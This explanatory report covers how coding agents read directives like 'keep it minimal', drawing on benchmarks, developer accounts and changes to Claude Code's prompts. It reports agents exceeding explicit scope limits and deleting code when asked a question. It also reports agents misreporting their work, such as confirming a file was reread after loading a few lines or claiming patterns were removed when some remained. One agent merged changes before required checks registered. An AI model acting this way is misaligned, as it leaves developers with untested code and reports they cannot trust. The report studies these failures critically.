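# Scope-limiting directives to coding agents: minimal changes and necessary verification

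## What scope-limiting directives ask of a coding agent

A scope-limiting directive is a developer's instruction to limit how much a coding agent changes or does, such as "keep changes minimal", "don't over-engineer" or "skip the busywork". Developers use these directives because agents can add things nobody requested, such as an extra helper function or a summary document, which someone then has to read. But a phrase like "keep it minimal" doesn't specify what to minimize. An agent may apply it to the code it delivers or to the reading and testing it does beforehand. If the agent cuts back on reading and testing, the developer may lose the check that would have caught a mistake.

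### Agents, harnesses and diffs

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop to complete a software task. The harness is the program around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and permissions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are both harnesses. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* uses "harness" for the loop and execution logic that all Codex products share. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a service call, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step.

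A short request can set off many such steps. In UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, slides for a programming course, a developer asks an agent to fix the handling of empty queries and run the relevant checks. The agent then runs six commands that don't change any code: a text search, a narrow set of tests, a listing of its own changes, a style checker, a type checker and finally the project's full test suite.

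The harness puts a system prompt before every conversation to tell the model what product it is running in and how to behave there. An instruction file, usually CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, contains project rules that the agent loads in each session. The developer's messages add further instructions. Claude Code combines all of these into one request to the model (Hallie, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, 2026), so a scope-limiting rule can come from any of these sources and can conflict with a rule from another. Anthropic's staff found such conflicts in their own sessions, where a single request might contain instructions both to leave documentation as appropriate and not to add comments (Anthropic, *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, 2026).

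The agent gives the developer a diff, or patch, which is the set of lines added, removed or changed. A test suite is a project's collection of automated checks, each of which runs some part of the program and compares the result with the expected one. A regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it. To refactor is to restructure code without altering what it does.

Verification is any step that produces evidence that a change works, such as running tests, reproducing a bug, or inspecting the callers of a function (the code that uses it). Rereading one's own code is weak evidence. The UT Austin slides describe an experiment by LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, that changed the harness but kept the same model. The original agent would write a solution, reread it, decide it looked fine and stop. The new harness required a verification pass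 before the agent could finish, along with some other changes, and the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8 to 66.5. The verification requirement contributed more than any other single change.

### SWE-bench Verified

Several of the 2026 experiments on over-large patches and on testing use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives its history. OpenAI selected the tasks from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three engineers. Each task starts from a resolved issue (a bug report or request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests used to grade its work. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue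 is fixed. The others already pass on the old code and should still pass afterward, so they catch regressions.

The usual score is the resolve rate, the share of tasks whose final patch passes the task's tests. In Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, 18 models resolved between 64.0% and 89.4% of tasks.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026. It had audited 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. It also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

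Faulty tests do less harm to a study that compares two wordings of a directive using the same model and tasks, because both wordings face the same tests. The comparison keeps most of its value even where the absolute score does not. Memorised fixes are a bigger problem. An agent that half remembers the right patch loses little by skipping the reading and the checks, so the benchmark may understate how much skipping them would hurt results on unfamiliar code. The resolve rate also depends only on whether the final patch passes, so it does not reflect whether the agent ran any tests or how much code it changed.

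### What the word "minimal" can restrict

Context makes clear what some directives limit. In an instruction file about code changes, HEAPLab, a research group at the Politecnico di Milano, tells the agent to "keep changes minimal and localized" and not to rename symbols, move files or restructure modules unless the request needs it. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, by contrast, reducing the "scope" of the agent's behaviour means fewer stray tool calls, less exploration and a faster answer. A developer who writes only "limit the scope" could mean either.

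A bare "keep it minimal" could also mean any of several things for which Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* offers separate sample instructions: the length of replies, the frequency of progress updates, the length of documents the model writes to disk and the scope of the task. It gives separate advice on verification.

Added tests and documentation are awkward to classify because they enlarge the diff without changing the product. Goel and colleagues report test edits separately from code edits, partly because the benchmark cannot grade them and partly because a reviewer may want them. Under the programming rule *Minimal but Complete*, tests and documentation are part of the change whenever its purpose calls for them. A purely structural change may need no new behaviour tests, while a change to a public interface may need documentation, examples and compatibility notes. Under this rule,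 a patch can be too small, leaving the reviewer with an incomplete, unexplained change.

"Busywork" is even harder to interpret, because calling work busywork means judging that it serves no purpose. Whether a test run serves a purpose often depends on its result, which the agent does not have yet.

Most of these readings fall on one side or the other of a single distinction. A limit on edits restricts what ends up in the diff. A limit on effort restricts what the agent does on the way there, including reading code and running tests. (The length of the final report belongs to neither; an agent can work for an hour and summarise the result in a sentence.)

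Anthropic's products have a separate control for effort. Hallie, who works on Claude Code, writes that its effort setting governs how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it continues with a task before checking in. She advises raising the setting when the model has gone wrong by skipping a file or not running the tests. Anthropic's *Effort*, the documentation for the same control, warns that in long agent prompts the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check at the lowest level. On the larger Claude Fable 5.2, the setting barely changes the length of replies, so a developer who wants a shorter report has to ask for one in the prompt.

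Limiting an agent's effort is sometimes reasonable. For example, a spelling correction in a comment doesn't warrant an hour of tests. Problems arise when a developer means to limit the edits but the agent cuts back on effort.

### One bug, three agents

Suppose a program shows a long list of items in pages and works out the number of pages like this:

```python
def total_pages(n, size):
    return n // size
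```

The `//` operator divides and rounds down, so with 101 items at 20 to a page the function returns 5 instead of 6, and the last item has no page. Changing one line to round up fixes the function. For example, `(n + size - 1) // size` gives 120 // 20 = 6.

An export routine writes the same list to a file. Whoever wrote it worked around the missing page by adding 1 to the result of `total_pages` instead of repairing the function. Before the repair, the export correctly produced 5 + 1 = 6 pages, but now it produces 6 + 1 = 7, with a blank page at the end. The workaround already failed when the items filled every page. For example, 100 items fill exactly 5 pages, but the export has always produced 6.

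| Version of the code | `total_pages`, 100 items | `total_pages`, 101 items | Export, 100 items | Export, 101 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Only `total_pages` repaired | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| `total_pages` repaired, export's extra 1 removed | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Three agents receive the bug report about the missing page, together with the words "keep it minimal, no busywork".

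Agent A edits the one line, runs nothing and reports that the bug is fixed. Agent B edits the same line, searches the project for other uses of `total_pages`, finds the export routine, removes the extra 1 and runs both calculations on 100 and 101 items. Agent C decides that the pagination code is poor and rewrites the module, adding a new class, new names and a configuration option.

Agent A's mistake was under-verification, which means finishing without a check that the risk of the change called for. The risk was visible from the start because other code may depend on any shared function, and a text search for callers would have taken about a second. Skipping that search would have been a mistake even if there had been no export routine. The patch would then have been correct, but A would have had no grounds for saying so. A needed to look at the callers because running the test suite might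 not have been enough if the project has no test for the export.

Agent C has over-edited, meaning it changed more code than the task required, though its rewrite may work perfectly. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) classes over-editing as a failure of maintenance because a needlessly large rewrite can pass the tests, so scoring by correctness alone misses it, but a reviewer still has to work out what changed and whether the change is safe. An agent can also make both errors at once by rewriting the module and running nothing.

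Agent B's two-line change is the smallest diff that repairs the page count without breaking the export. Its second line may look like a small act of disobedience because it is in a file that the bug report never mentions, but the repair requires it. Judging obedience by the size of the diff would rank Agent A first, since A changed only one line.

Goel and colleagues distinguish three definitions of the "smallest" patch. A global minimum has the fewest blocks of changed lines among all patches that pass a given check, but searching for it is impractical. A semantic minimum is the smallest change in behaviour that meets a specification, but few projects have a specification precise enough to identify it. They therefore adopt 1-minimality, which means that removing any single block from the patch makes the check fail.

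Whether B's patch is 1-minimal depends on the tests. If the tests cover `total_pages` and the export, both lines are necessary. If they cover only `total_pages`, restoring the export's extra 1 breaks no test, so the line that prevents the regression counts as unneeded. Goel and colleagues allow for this by treating their count of unneeded blocks as an upper bound and by grading human developers' patches the same way.

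B could find the second line only by searching and reading, which don't appear in the diff. If B had found no other callers, its patch would have been identical to A's, and only the command log would have shown that B had checked. A script that an agent writes to reproduce a bug and deletes after the fix doesn't appear in the diff either. A limit on effort can therefore undermine a limit on edits, because an agent that isn't allowed to look around can't tell how small a correct change can be.

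The pattern occurs in real code. UT Austin's *Changing code you do not fully understand*, another lecture in the programming course, takes an example from the build rules that turn the course's scripts into slides. Changing a shared outline file did not trigger a rebuild of the slides that depended on it. The most local patch would have added the missing dependency for one set of slides and left 11 others out of date. A text search found all 12. The lecture recommends the smallest change that restores the rule for the whole group, even though it takes more characters. It also recommends keeping any larger migration out of the bug fix, advice that would have helped Agent C.

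### Why a colleague seldom needs the longer version

A human colleague who hears "keep it minimal" rarely makes A's mistake or C's. In a team that tests every change before merging it, nobody takes "minimal" to mean untested. The colleague also knows whether the export feeds customers' invoices or a demonstration that three people will see, and if in doubt can ask whether changing the export is allowed. OpenAI notes that issues in open-source projects were likewise written for people, often amid long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, though studying nearby code and conventions can settle some of what the text leaves open. An agent can do that reading if it doesn't dismiss it as busywork. It can also ask, but often nobody is watching the session, and agents don't reliably ask. According to Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), when Claude's instructions leave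 something open, it has to decide based on its best guess of what the user wants. Ji and colleagues gave agents deliberately vague instructions for operations work, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release, with confirmation prompts switched off. In more than half of the runs in which the agents acted, they touched the wrong object or did more than the task allowed.

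## Reports from developers: skipped checks and ignored limits

Developers who write about their coding agents complain of skipped checks, unrequested edits, or both. *A small Antigravity workflow skill to reduce over-editing and unverified fixes* presents one set of instructions against both problems for Google's coding tool Antigravity. A complaint can show how agents read scope-limiting directives only if the developer had given one. In three detailed accounts of skipped work, the developer had given no such directive.

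### Skipped work without a limit

Christopher Meiklejohn, in *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (2026), describes a social app built with Claude Code. The project's instruction file said, in bold, "Write a new test for every new user-facing behavior." By 8 March the agent had written 154 end-to-end tests, including 33 for a feature called tour crews and 25 for another called song battles. No test submitted a post through the form, which is the one thing every user of the app does. The eleven tests in a file named for posts only checked that pages appeared. Other tests needed a post to like or bookmark, so the agent wrote a helper function that created one by calling the server directly.

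The instruction, read literally, didn't cover this gap, because it requires tests of new behaviour and the app was already in use when the rule was added to the file on 23 February. Meiklejohn calls the gap "a prioritization failure, not a capability failure". His explanation is that the agent tests whatever it has just built, and no later session was about posting.

The way the agent merged its finished tests is harder to excuse. GitHub, which hosts the project, can block a change from merging until the automated checks pass. But for a few seconds after someone proposes a change, those checks haven't yet registered as required and the merge button works. The agent began pushing, proposing and merging changes within that gap. Meiklejohn noticed because merged changes showed no checks at all, passed or failed. Some of the checks later failed on code already in the main branch. Nothing in his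 account suggests that he had asked the agent to hurry or to check less.

Meiklejohn then asked for a report of which code the tests exercised. The agent produced one, but it also put part of the measuring code into the production server, which crashed on startup. Starting the ordinary build once would have revealed the problem. He also counts 202 fixes among 833 commits (saved sets of changes) and blames the agent for them. That figure is hard to interpret without a comparable project written by people.

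*Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a 1 February 2026 post on New York University's computer science site, describes a different kind of shortcut. The author worked at least 15 hours a day, mostly with Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.5, on a Python program that analyses code in a specialised language. The agent tended to look for the smallest patch that passed the current tests. For example, it matched text patterns to tell variables from theorems and definitions. When the patterns proved insufficient, it added rules of thumb, such as treating any word of fewer than three characters as a variable. Sometimes it identified the root cause of a bug, said that fixing it would take a lot of work, and patched the symptom downstream instead.

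The author caught this by watching the code as it appeared and stopping the agent at the first sign of pattern matching. Even that wasn't reliable, because the agent once reported that it had removed all the patterns when some remained. The agent also ran many checks from the command line but didn't save them, so they couldn't catch later regressions. Once the author sketched a better design, the agent implemented it well. The author guesses that models learn this "pragmatic patching" from software that people wrote under deadlines.

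Those patches look as if the agent had misread a directive to "keep changes minimal", but the author had not put one in the instruction file. So a developer who gives that directive and gets a shallow patch can't assume the directive caused it.

*Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, written when Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's newest model, describes a developer who used a hook, a script that the harness runs at set moments, to occasionally instruct Claude to reread a file of coding rules before doing anything else and then confirm that it had. The file-reading tool accepts a limit on the number of lines, and over seven rereads Claude loaded 30, 30, 15, 12, 5, 10 and 10 lines. Even the longest reads covered only about a fifth of the file, and the developer noticed only afterwards.

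The author traces the habit to an occasion when the hook fired twice in a row. The agent had just read the whole file, so a second full reading would have been pointless, and from then on it kept the readings short. In effect, it treated the step as busywork, though nobody had told it to avoid busywork. The author concludes that the agent followed the wording of the instruction but missed its purpose, and has since added the purpose to the instruction. One commenter fairly objected that the post never shows the agent breaking any of the coding rules, so the short readings may have done no harm. The post does show that the agent's confirmation was no evidence that it had read the file.

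### One task under two sets of built-in wording

The developers above may have had a scope-limiting directive in their sessions without writing one, because a harness can add its own. In April 2026, Claude Code's system prompt included lines such as "Try the simplest approach first".

In *Claude Code Prompt Patcher*, the developer roman01la (2026) tried to determine the effect of those lines. roman01la counted 15 to 20 places in the built-in prompts that called for minimal work and three or four that called for thoroughness. The patcher rewrites eleven passages, for instance replacing advice to try the simplest approach with advice to choose one that "correctly and completely solves the problem". The original and patched versions were then given the same task of porting Box2D, a physics library of about 30,000 lines of C, to JavaScript with a working demonstration.

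The agent wrote 1,419 lines with the original wording and 1,885 with the new wording. The shorter program checked every pair of objects for collisions. The longer one used a tree structure to rule out distant pairs, as Box2D does, and split each time step into four smaller ones for stability. According to roman01la, the first was a generic physics engine that took shortcuts, and the second was closer to a real port.

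This is the only report that varies the directive while holding the task fixed, which makes it more informative than a complaint. But it covers only one run of each version, and two runs with identical wording might have differed as much. Besides lifting restrictions, the patch added several instructions to do extra work, such as repairing fragile code nearby. roman01la also compared the features of the two programs but didn't record how much either agent tested, so the difference, if real, concerns how ambitious the solution was and provides little evidence about verification.

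Developers who discussed the patch in *Was there a change in Claude Code system prompt at that time* didn't agree that the built-in wording was wrong. One said that older Claude models had added layer after layer of abstraction, and that many people still kept "do not over-engineer" lines in their own instruction files, which now add to the built-in ones. The same commenter was happy with a "stupid and hacky" approach in one project but wanted the agent to work as hard as possible in another.

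### Limits that agents ignored

The usual complaint from developers who wrote a limit themselves is that the agent exceeded it. Many examples come from the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In *Claude-3.7 doesn't follow instructions and is too autonomous* (2025), a user had told the agent to "keep modifications minimal and not alter any other content", but the agent changed the program's logic and the text of its log messages.

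In another thread from early 2025, *Proactive / Extra changes*, a staff member suggested adding the rule "Only do the changes I request, and nothing more!" The user already had similar rules, but they only "kinda" worked, and only when the user repeated them in every message. About a year later, an Antigravity user reported a similar experience in *Model not planning, just going ahead*. A rule in capitals in the instruction file, requiring permission before any edit, had no effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but adding "Do not make edits." to the end of the prompt worked. Both users found that a limit worked better in the message than in a standing file. However, the Antigravity user had also changed the wording from a condition to a flat prohibition, which may have helped as much as the position.

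The clearest wording appears in *Agent repeatedly ignores user rules and makes changes beyond explicit scope*, which concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a Cursor version from late December 2025. The user asked for a change to one file and added "DO NOT CHANGE ANYTHING ELSE". The agent acknowledged the instruction but edited several files. An instruction that strict can be a mistake, since it would have forbidden the second line of Agent B's repair in the pagination example. But this user had allowed for such cases with project rules that required the agent to stop and ask whenever it saw a need to go further, and it didn't ask. Cursor's staff called the behaviour a known issue.

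*Composer having a run on neglecting rules* (2026) gives the most detail. On 28 May a user asked Cursor's own model, Composer 2 Fast, to add states and transitions to a control program. The agent also split up an existing routine and added helper functions, two of which had only one caller each, despite a rule against single-use helpers. When the user asked what a certain input was for, the agent deleted the input. The user then told it to record this in an incident report and change nothing else, but it put the input back. The changes were easy to notice because Cursor asks for approval of each batch of edits and the same lines kept returning.

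Two details weaken the case a little. The user's broadest rule, never to refactor without permission, was added to the settings only after the first complaint. The project also had a convention allowing named helpers in large control modules, so on that point the agent had two rules to choose from, similar to the conflicting instructions Anthropic found in its own sessions. Neither detail excuses deleting code in response to a question. A reply in the thread calls such rules "soft constraints" and recommends Cursor's Plan Mode, which blocks edits until the user approves a plan.

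None of these users could see what the agent would have done without the limit. *Linear @Cursor cloud agent (Sonnet 4.5) makes overly broad edits*, which mentions no limit, describes an agent that was asked for a copy-to-clipboard button and changed about 18 files, fixing unrelated errors and deleting comments. If a directive had cut that diff to four files, the user could still have complained about unrelated edits.

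One report, Seeking Gradient's *How I Got My AI Agent to Stop Doing Busy Work* (19 March 2026), gives an agent's instructions before and after a revision. The agent was supposed to build web pages for small businesses, but it spent its first days on things like a template for verification logs. Its original instructions said "Builder, not planner", though as the author observes, a template is also something one builds. The author rewrote them to define real progress as pages built, audits completed and sites deployed, and to list what didn't count, including templates, checklists and process documents.

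The next day the agent built several pages that a separate review graded A- to A. It also produced eight documents, including a runbook, an approval brief and a blank contact log, to send three emails. The author concludes that the old pattern continued under the new rules but still recommends the list of forbidden work as the easiest fix. The evidence for the list is weaker than the author suggests, because the same commit also doubled how often the agent ran and instructed it to hand coding over to Claude Code, which the author elsewhere calls the biggest single change in behaviour. The author also reports 17 completed tasks, but the breakdown in the post adds up to 14.

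The list of forbidden work included verification logs and separate verification tasks, which an agent could easily have taken as permission to stop verifying. This agent apparently kept verifying, since the author records that it checked one client's testimonials against their sources.

### What such reports can establish

None of these reports clearly shows an agent treating a developer's own "keep it minimal" as permission to skip a test, but the mistake could still be common. Developers see unrequested edits in the diff they have to approve, whereas they see no sign of a skipped test until something breaks, and few would then connect the failure with a phrase in an instruction file. Forum complaints will therefore over-represent ignored limits relative to skipped tests.

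The reports establish that each failure occurs and describe it in enough detail to build a test around. They don't show how often the failures occur, because people whose agents behave well have little reason to post. They are also poor evidence about causes, as the complaints about Claude Code in early 2026 show. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, argued that the product had become unreliable for complex work. According to TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*, the analysis behind this claim covered more than 6,800 sessions and nearly 235,000 tool calls.

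In the Hacker News discussion of that complaint, *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, one user wrote that the phrase "simplest fix" had become a sign that broken code would follow. Others had not noticed a problem, which they credited to splitting their work into small, well-specified tasks. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team pointed to two changes in default settings. The model had set its own thinking time since 9 February and had run at medium effort since 3 March. Anthropic could not reproduce the problem at first, but later traced a wave of complaints from those months to three separate changes, one of which was a new instruction to be less verbose. Developers who saw an agent cut corners that spring could not tell whether the cause was a changed setting, a changed prompt or chance.

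### How often agents follow their instruction files

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) avoids the self-selection by starting from public code instead of complaints. The researchers collected 621 versions of instruction files from GitHub and matched them to 6,541 commits that agents made while those versions were in force, across 268 projects. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions, and the researchers kept the 6,552 that it classed as explicit, describing a concrete action, and leaving a trace in the files.

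For each of these instructions, a second model wrote ten small programs to check compliance. To test the programs, it also wrote ten pairs of made-up commits, with one commit in each pair following the instruction and the other breaking it. Voria and colleagues accepted a program if it classified at least two pairs correctly and its results mostly matched those of another program. This gave them checks for 4,123 instructions, 2,053 of which applied to at least one commit.

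The average compliance rate for an instruction was 59.8%, but agents followed most instructions either always or never. They followed 54.4% of instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in some.

Small samples explain some of this split, but not all of it. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and an instruction with a single commit can only score 0% or 100%. But suppose agents had an independent 60% chance of following an instruction at each relevant commit. Over three commits, an instruction would get a perfect score with probability 0.6³, or about 22%, and a score of zero with probability 0.4³, or about 6%. The other 72% would fall in between, and that share would grow with more commits. Among instructions with at least three commits, Voria and colleagues found only 12.7% in between.

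So when an agent breaks a developer's rule, it probably breaks that rule every time rather than occasionally, which fits the forum users who write "consistently" and "always". Confirming that the agent follows a few rules is also little evidence that it follows the others.

Compliance differed by type of instruction:

| Type of instruction | Instructions checked | Mean compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% |
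| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

Agents followed rules about how to write code (implementation details) more often than rules about testing it. This was the only difference between instruction types that remained when the researchers left out instructions with few commits. Mean compliance was 66.0% for GitHub Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for OpenAI Codex. Copilot's lead over Claude Code also remained, but it may not reflect greater obedience, because the files written for different agents contain different instructions.

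The study's main weakness is its checking programs. When one of the researchers inspected 94 of them by hand, 27 didn't correctly implement their instruction. Often the program treated an example from the instruction file, such as a particular filename, as a requirement. A program with that fault will fail nearly every commit, and an overly lenient one will pass nearly every commit, so faulty programs probably inflate both peaks. The study also didn't observe what agents would have done without an instruction, so some of the rules with perfect scores may describe what the agent does anyway.

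This method can't check most scope-limiting directives. Running a command leaves no trace in the finished files, so the study couldn't check whether an agent obeyed an instruction to run the linter (the researchers' own example) or to skip it. Edits do appear in the diff, but checking whether they stayed within a limit requires information about what the task required. The study's programs received only the before and after versions of the changed files, the commit message and the branch name.

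## Claude Code's built-in rules on restraint and their revision in 2026

Anthropic builds scope-limiting directives into Claude Code, and users can add their own. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in September that Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its chat apps but not those of Claude Code. Outsiders therefore know the wording mainly from developers who extract it from the program. One collection of these extracts, Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts*, contained 515 pieces of text in June 2026. Claude Code adds many of them only under certain conditions, so two users may get different rules.

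Anthropic publishes advice for people who write their own prompts. Its sample text against over-engineering closely matches rules that developers have found inside Claude Code.

### The wording for Claude Opus 4.5

In October 2025 Anthropic's prompting guide contained no warning about over-engineering, and suggested that customers who missed the "above and beyond" behaviour of earlier models ask for it. Anthropic added the warning with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, as it stood in November 2026, still includes it under the heading "Overeagerness", and still names only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as models that tend to create extra files, add unnecessary abstractions and build in flexibility nobody requested. Anthropic offers a sample instruction for developers who see this behaviour.

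The sample begins by allowing only changes that are "directly requested or clearly necessary". This limits edits but not searching or testing. The words "clearly necessary" leave room for Agent B's fix to the pagination bug, which needed a second line that nobody had requested. But "clearly" is a difficult standard to apply, because the need for that line became clear only after B had searched. Agent A never searched, so as far as A could tell, its one-line patch also followed the rule. The sample also doesn't mention tests, so an agent has to judge whether a new regression test is necessary or an unrequested extra.

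The rule "A bug fix doesn't need surrounding code cleaned up" also limits edits, and it would have prevented Agent C's rewrite. To apply it, the agent has to tell cleanup from repair. The export's extra 1 looks like clutter and is in another file, so an agent that judges by appearance or location might leave it alone. A better test is whether the program misbehaves if the line stays.

The sample's advice on validation, which means checking a value before using it, is harder to apply. Anthropic tells the agent not to add checks for situations that can't happen, to "trust internal code and framework guarantees", and to validate only at system boundaries, such as user input. Suppose the agent notices that `total_pages` crashes when `size` is 0. If `size` is a constant in the program, a check would be useless. If visitors can set it in the web address, the check belongs where the program reads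 the address. The agent must trace where the value comes from to find out which is true, so avoiding an unnecessary check requires reading more code. But an agent could also take "trust internal code", the phrase in the sample that comes closest to a limit on effort, as a reason not to read that code at all.

Anthropic's *Anti-Overengineering Prompt*, a copy of the Opus 4.5 wording from January 2026, has a rule that the current guide lacks. It advises against backwards-compatibility shims (extra code that keeps an old interface working) "when you can just change the code". Changing the code is safe only if the agent has found everything that depends on the old interface.

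### An instruction to verify, for Anthropic's staff

None of these clauses requires the agent to check its work, though Claude Code's own prompt once did. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compares the prompt before and after a September 2025 release. Anthropic deleted an instruction to verify the solution with tests if possible, and another, marked "VERY IMPORTANT", to run the style and type checkers. The comparison suggests that training had probably made these lines unnecessary, which is plausible but a guess. The same release dropped a flat ban on adding comments.

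*Doing Tasks*, a third-party copy of part of Claude Code's source from April 2026 or earlier, contains a later version of the corresponding part of the prompt. Its rules for all users include most of the Opus 4.5 sample, nearly word for word, and add that "three similar lines of code is better than a premature abstraction". Some lines call for more work, such as reading a file before proposing changes to it and leaving no "half-finished implementations", but these rules don't include an instruction to run tests.

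Claude Code added a second set of rules only when the user worked at Anthropic. These rules told the agent to verify that its work ran before reporting a task complete, and continued: "Minimum complexity means no gold-plating, not skipping the finish line." The agent also had to disclose any check it had skipped.

Someone at Anthropic had evidently seen, or at least foreseen, an agent treating a demand for simplicity as permission to stop early. It is unclear from the source why only staff received the correction. Anthropic may have been testing it before a wider release, since another staff-only rule, to write no comments by default, later appeared in Anthropic's account of the general prompt. Other parts of the prompt may also have covered verification. Even so, the copy fits roman01la's count from the same spring, in which calls for minimal work far outnumbered calls for thoroughness.

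| Version of Claude Code's prompt | Rule on comments | Rule on verification |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 2025 | None unless the user asks | Test if possible; run style and type checkers |
| Version 2.0, September 2025 | Ban deleted | Both lines deleted |
| About April 2026, all users | Only where the logic isn't self-evident | None among the rules for doing tasks |
| About April 2026, Anthropic staff | None by default | Run the test or script before reporting completion |
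| July 2026, newest models | Match the surrounding code | Guidance in a separate file, loaded when needed |

### The brevity instruction of April 2026

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) gives a rare measurement of how much a single line in a prompt can worsen a model's performance. Of the three changes behind that spring's complaints, two did not involve prompt wording. The first lowered the default effort setting, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The second introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.

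The third was an instruction that Anthropic added on 16 April, when it released Claude Opus 4.7, a wordy model. The instruction limited the text between tool calls (the steps in which the agent reads, edits or runs something) to 25 words, and final replies to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". Anthropic had found no regressions in several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, it removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

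Read literally, the instruction restricts only what the agent writes to the user, not its edits or effort, yet the agent's code got worse. Anthropic doesn't explain why. The agent may do some of its reasoning in the text between tool calls, and Anthropic does say that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems. Or the agent may have taken the demand for short messages as a request for less work, and checked less. Counting the tests it ran with and without the instruction would help distinguish these explanations, but Anthropic published no such count. It also doesn't identify the evaluation or say whether 3% means percentage points. Still, a drop of the same size on two models is less likely to be chance than a drop on one.

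The instruction was in force for only four days, so it can't explain complaints from March. It may not have been completely removed, since InfoQ (2026) reported that a Reddit user still found verbosity instructions in the prompt after Anthropic's announcement. But the program contains hundreds of conditional pieces of text, so finding a sentence there doesn't show that the model receives it or that Anthropic meant to remove it.

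After the investigation, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact version that customers get. The staff-only rules show one way the versions could differ. An engineer whose agent was told to run the test before finishing would have been less likely to notice that customers' agents were stopping early, though Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened. The company also committed to running a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the prompt, and to continuing the line-by-line removals.

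### The reduction of July 2026

On 24 July 2026 Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, wrote that Anthropic had removed over 80% of its system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". He supported the change partly because staff had found conflicting rules in their own sessions. He wrote that Claude could usually still work out what the user wanted, but had to think harder to do so. Many of the rules were meant to prevent the worst mistakes of older models. For example, those models often wrote incorrect comments, so Anthropic had accepted a rule against comments even though it knew the rule would sometimes be wrong.

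That rule prohibited comments by default and limited any comment to one short line. Its replacement calls for code that reads like the code around it, in "comment density, naming, and idiom". Both rules limit edits, but the old limit was the same for every project, while the new one depends on the project's existing code. The new rule suits a complicated module that already has the long explanations it needs, but in a badly documented project, an agent that follows it will write more badly documented code.

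Guidance on verification and code review moved into skills, files of instructions that the agent loads when it judges them relevant. Shihipar explains that not every task needed this guidance, although it was crucial for those that did. The agent therefore has to recognise when a task needs it, and an agent that has already taken "no busywork" to mean "don't test" has little reason to open a file about testing. Shihipar writes that Claude Code has become very good at loading the right material at the right time, but gives no figures.

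In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), his colleague Cat Wu described how one instruction changed. The prompt had told the agent always to verify changes to the front end, the part of a program that users see. Wu objected that a user may just want a quick fix to one piece of on-screen text, and running the whole app for that is probably excessive. The new instruction is to run the app after larger changes, because testing the server alone can't fully show what the user experiences. Wu immediately doubted this version too, since "large" is vague and small changes might also need a test. The pagination bug supports her doubt, since a one-line repair put a blank page in the export.

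In the same conversation, Shihipar said that "do not do this" instructions act on Claude as a very strong impulse, which becomes confusing when a user later asks for the opposite. This is the most specific harm that anyone at Anthropic attributes to the old rules. Anthropic's public evidence for it is what staff saw in transcripts.

### What unchanged scores can show

Scores that don't fall when Anthropic deletes most of the prompt are good evidence that the newest models didn't need the deleted text as a whole to do well on those evaluations, but they don't show which rules, if any, were harmful. The score would stay the same if Anthropic deleted a hundred rules that did nothing, or one rule that raised it by two points and another that lowered it by two. Shihipar quotes the comment rule but doesn't list what was deleted or say whether the ban on cleanup around a bug fix was kept.

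"No measurable loss" rules out only losses large enough for the evaluations to detect. Suppose an evaluation has 500 tasks, as SWE-bench Verified does, and the agent resolves 80% of them. If the tasks are independent, the score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The difference between two separate runs has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a single comparison would usually miss a real loss of 3 points. Testing both prompts on the same tasks and repeating the runs reduces this error. Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks or runs it used.

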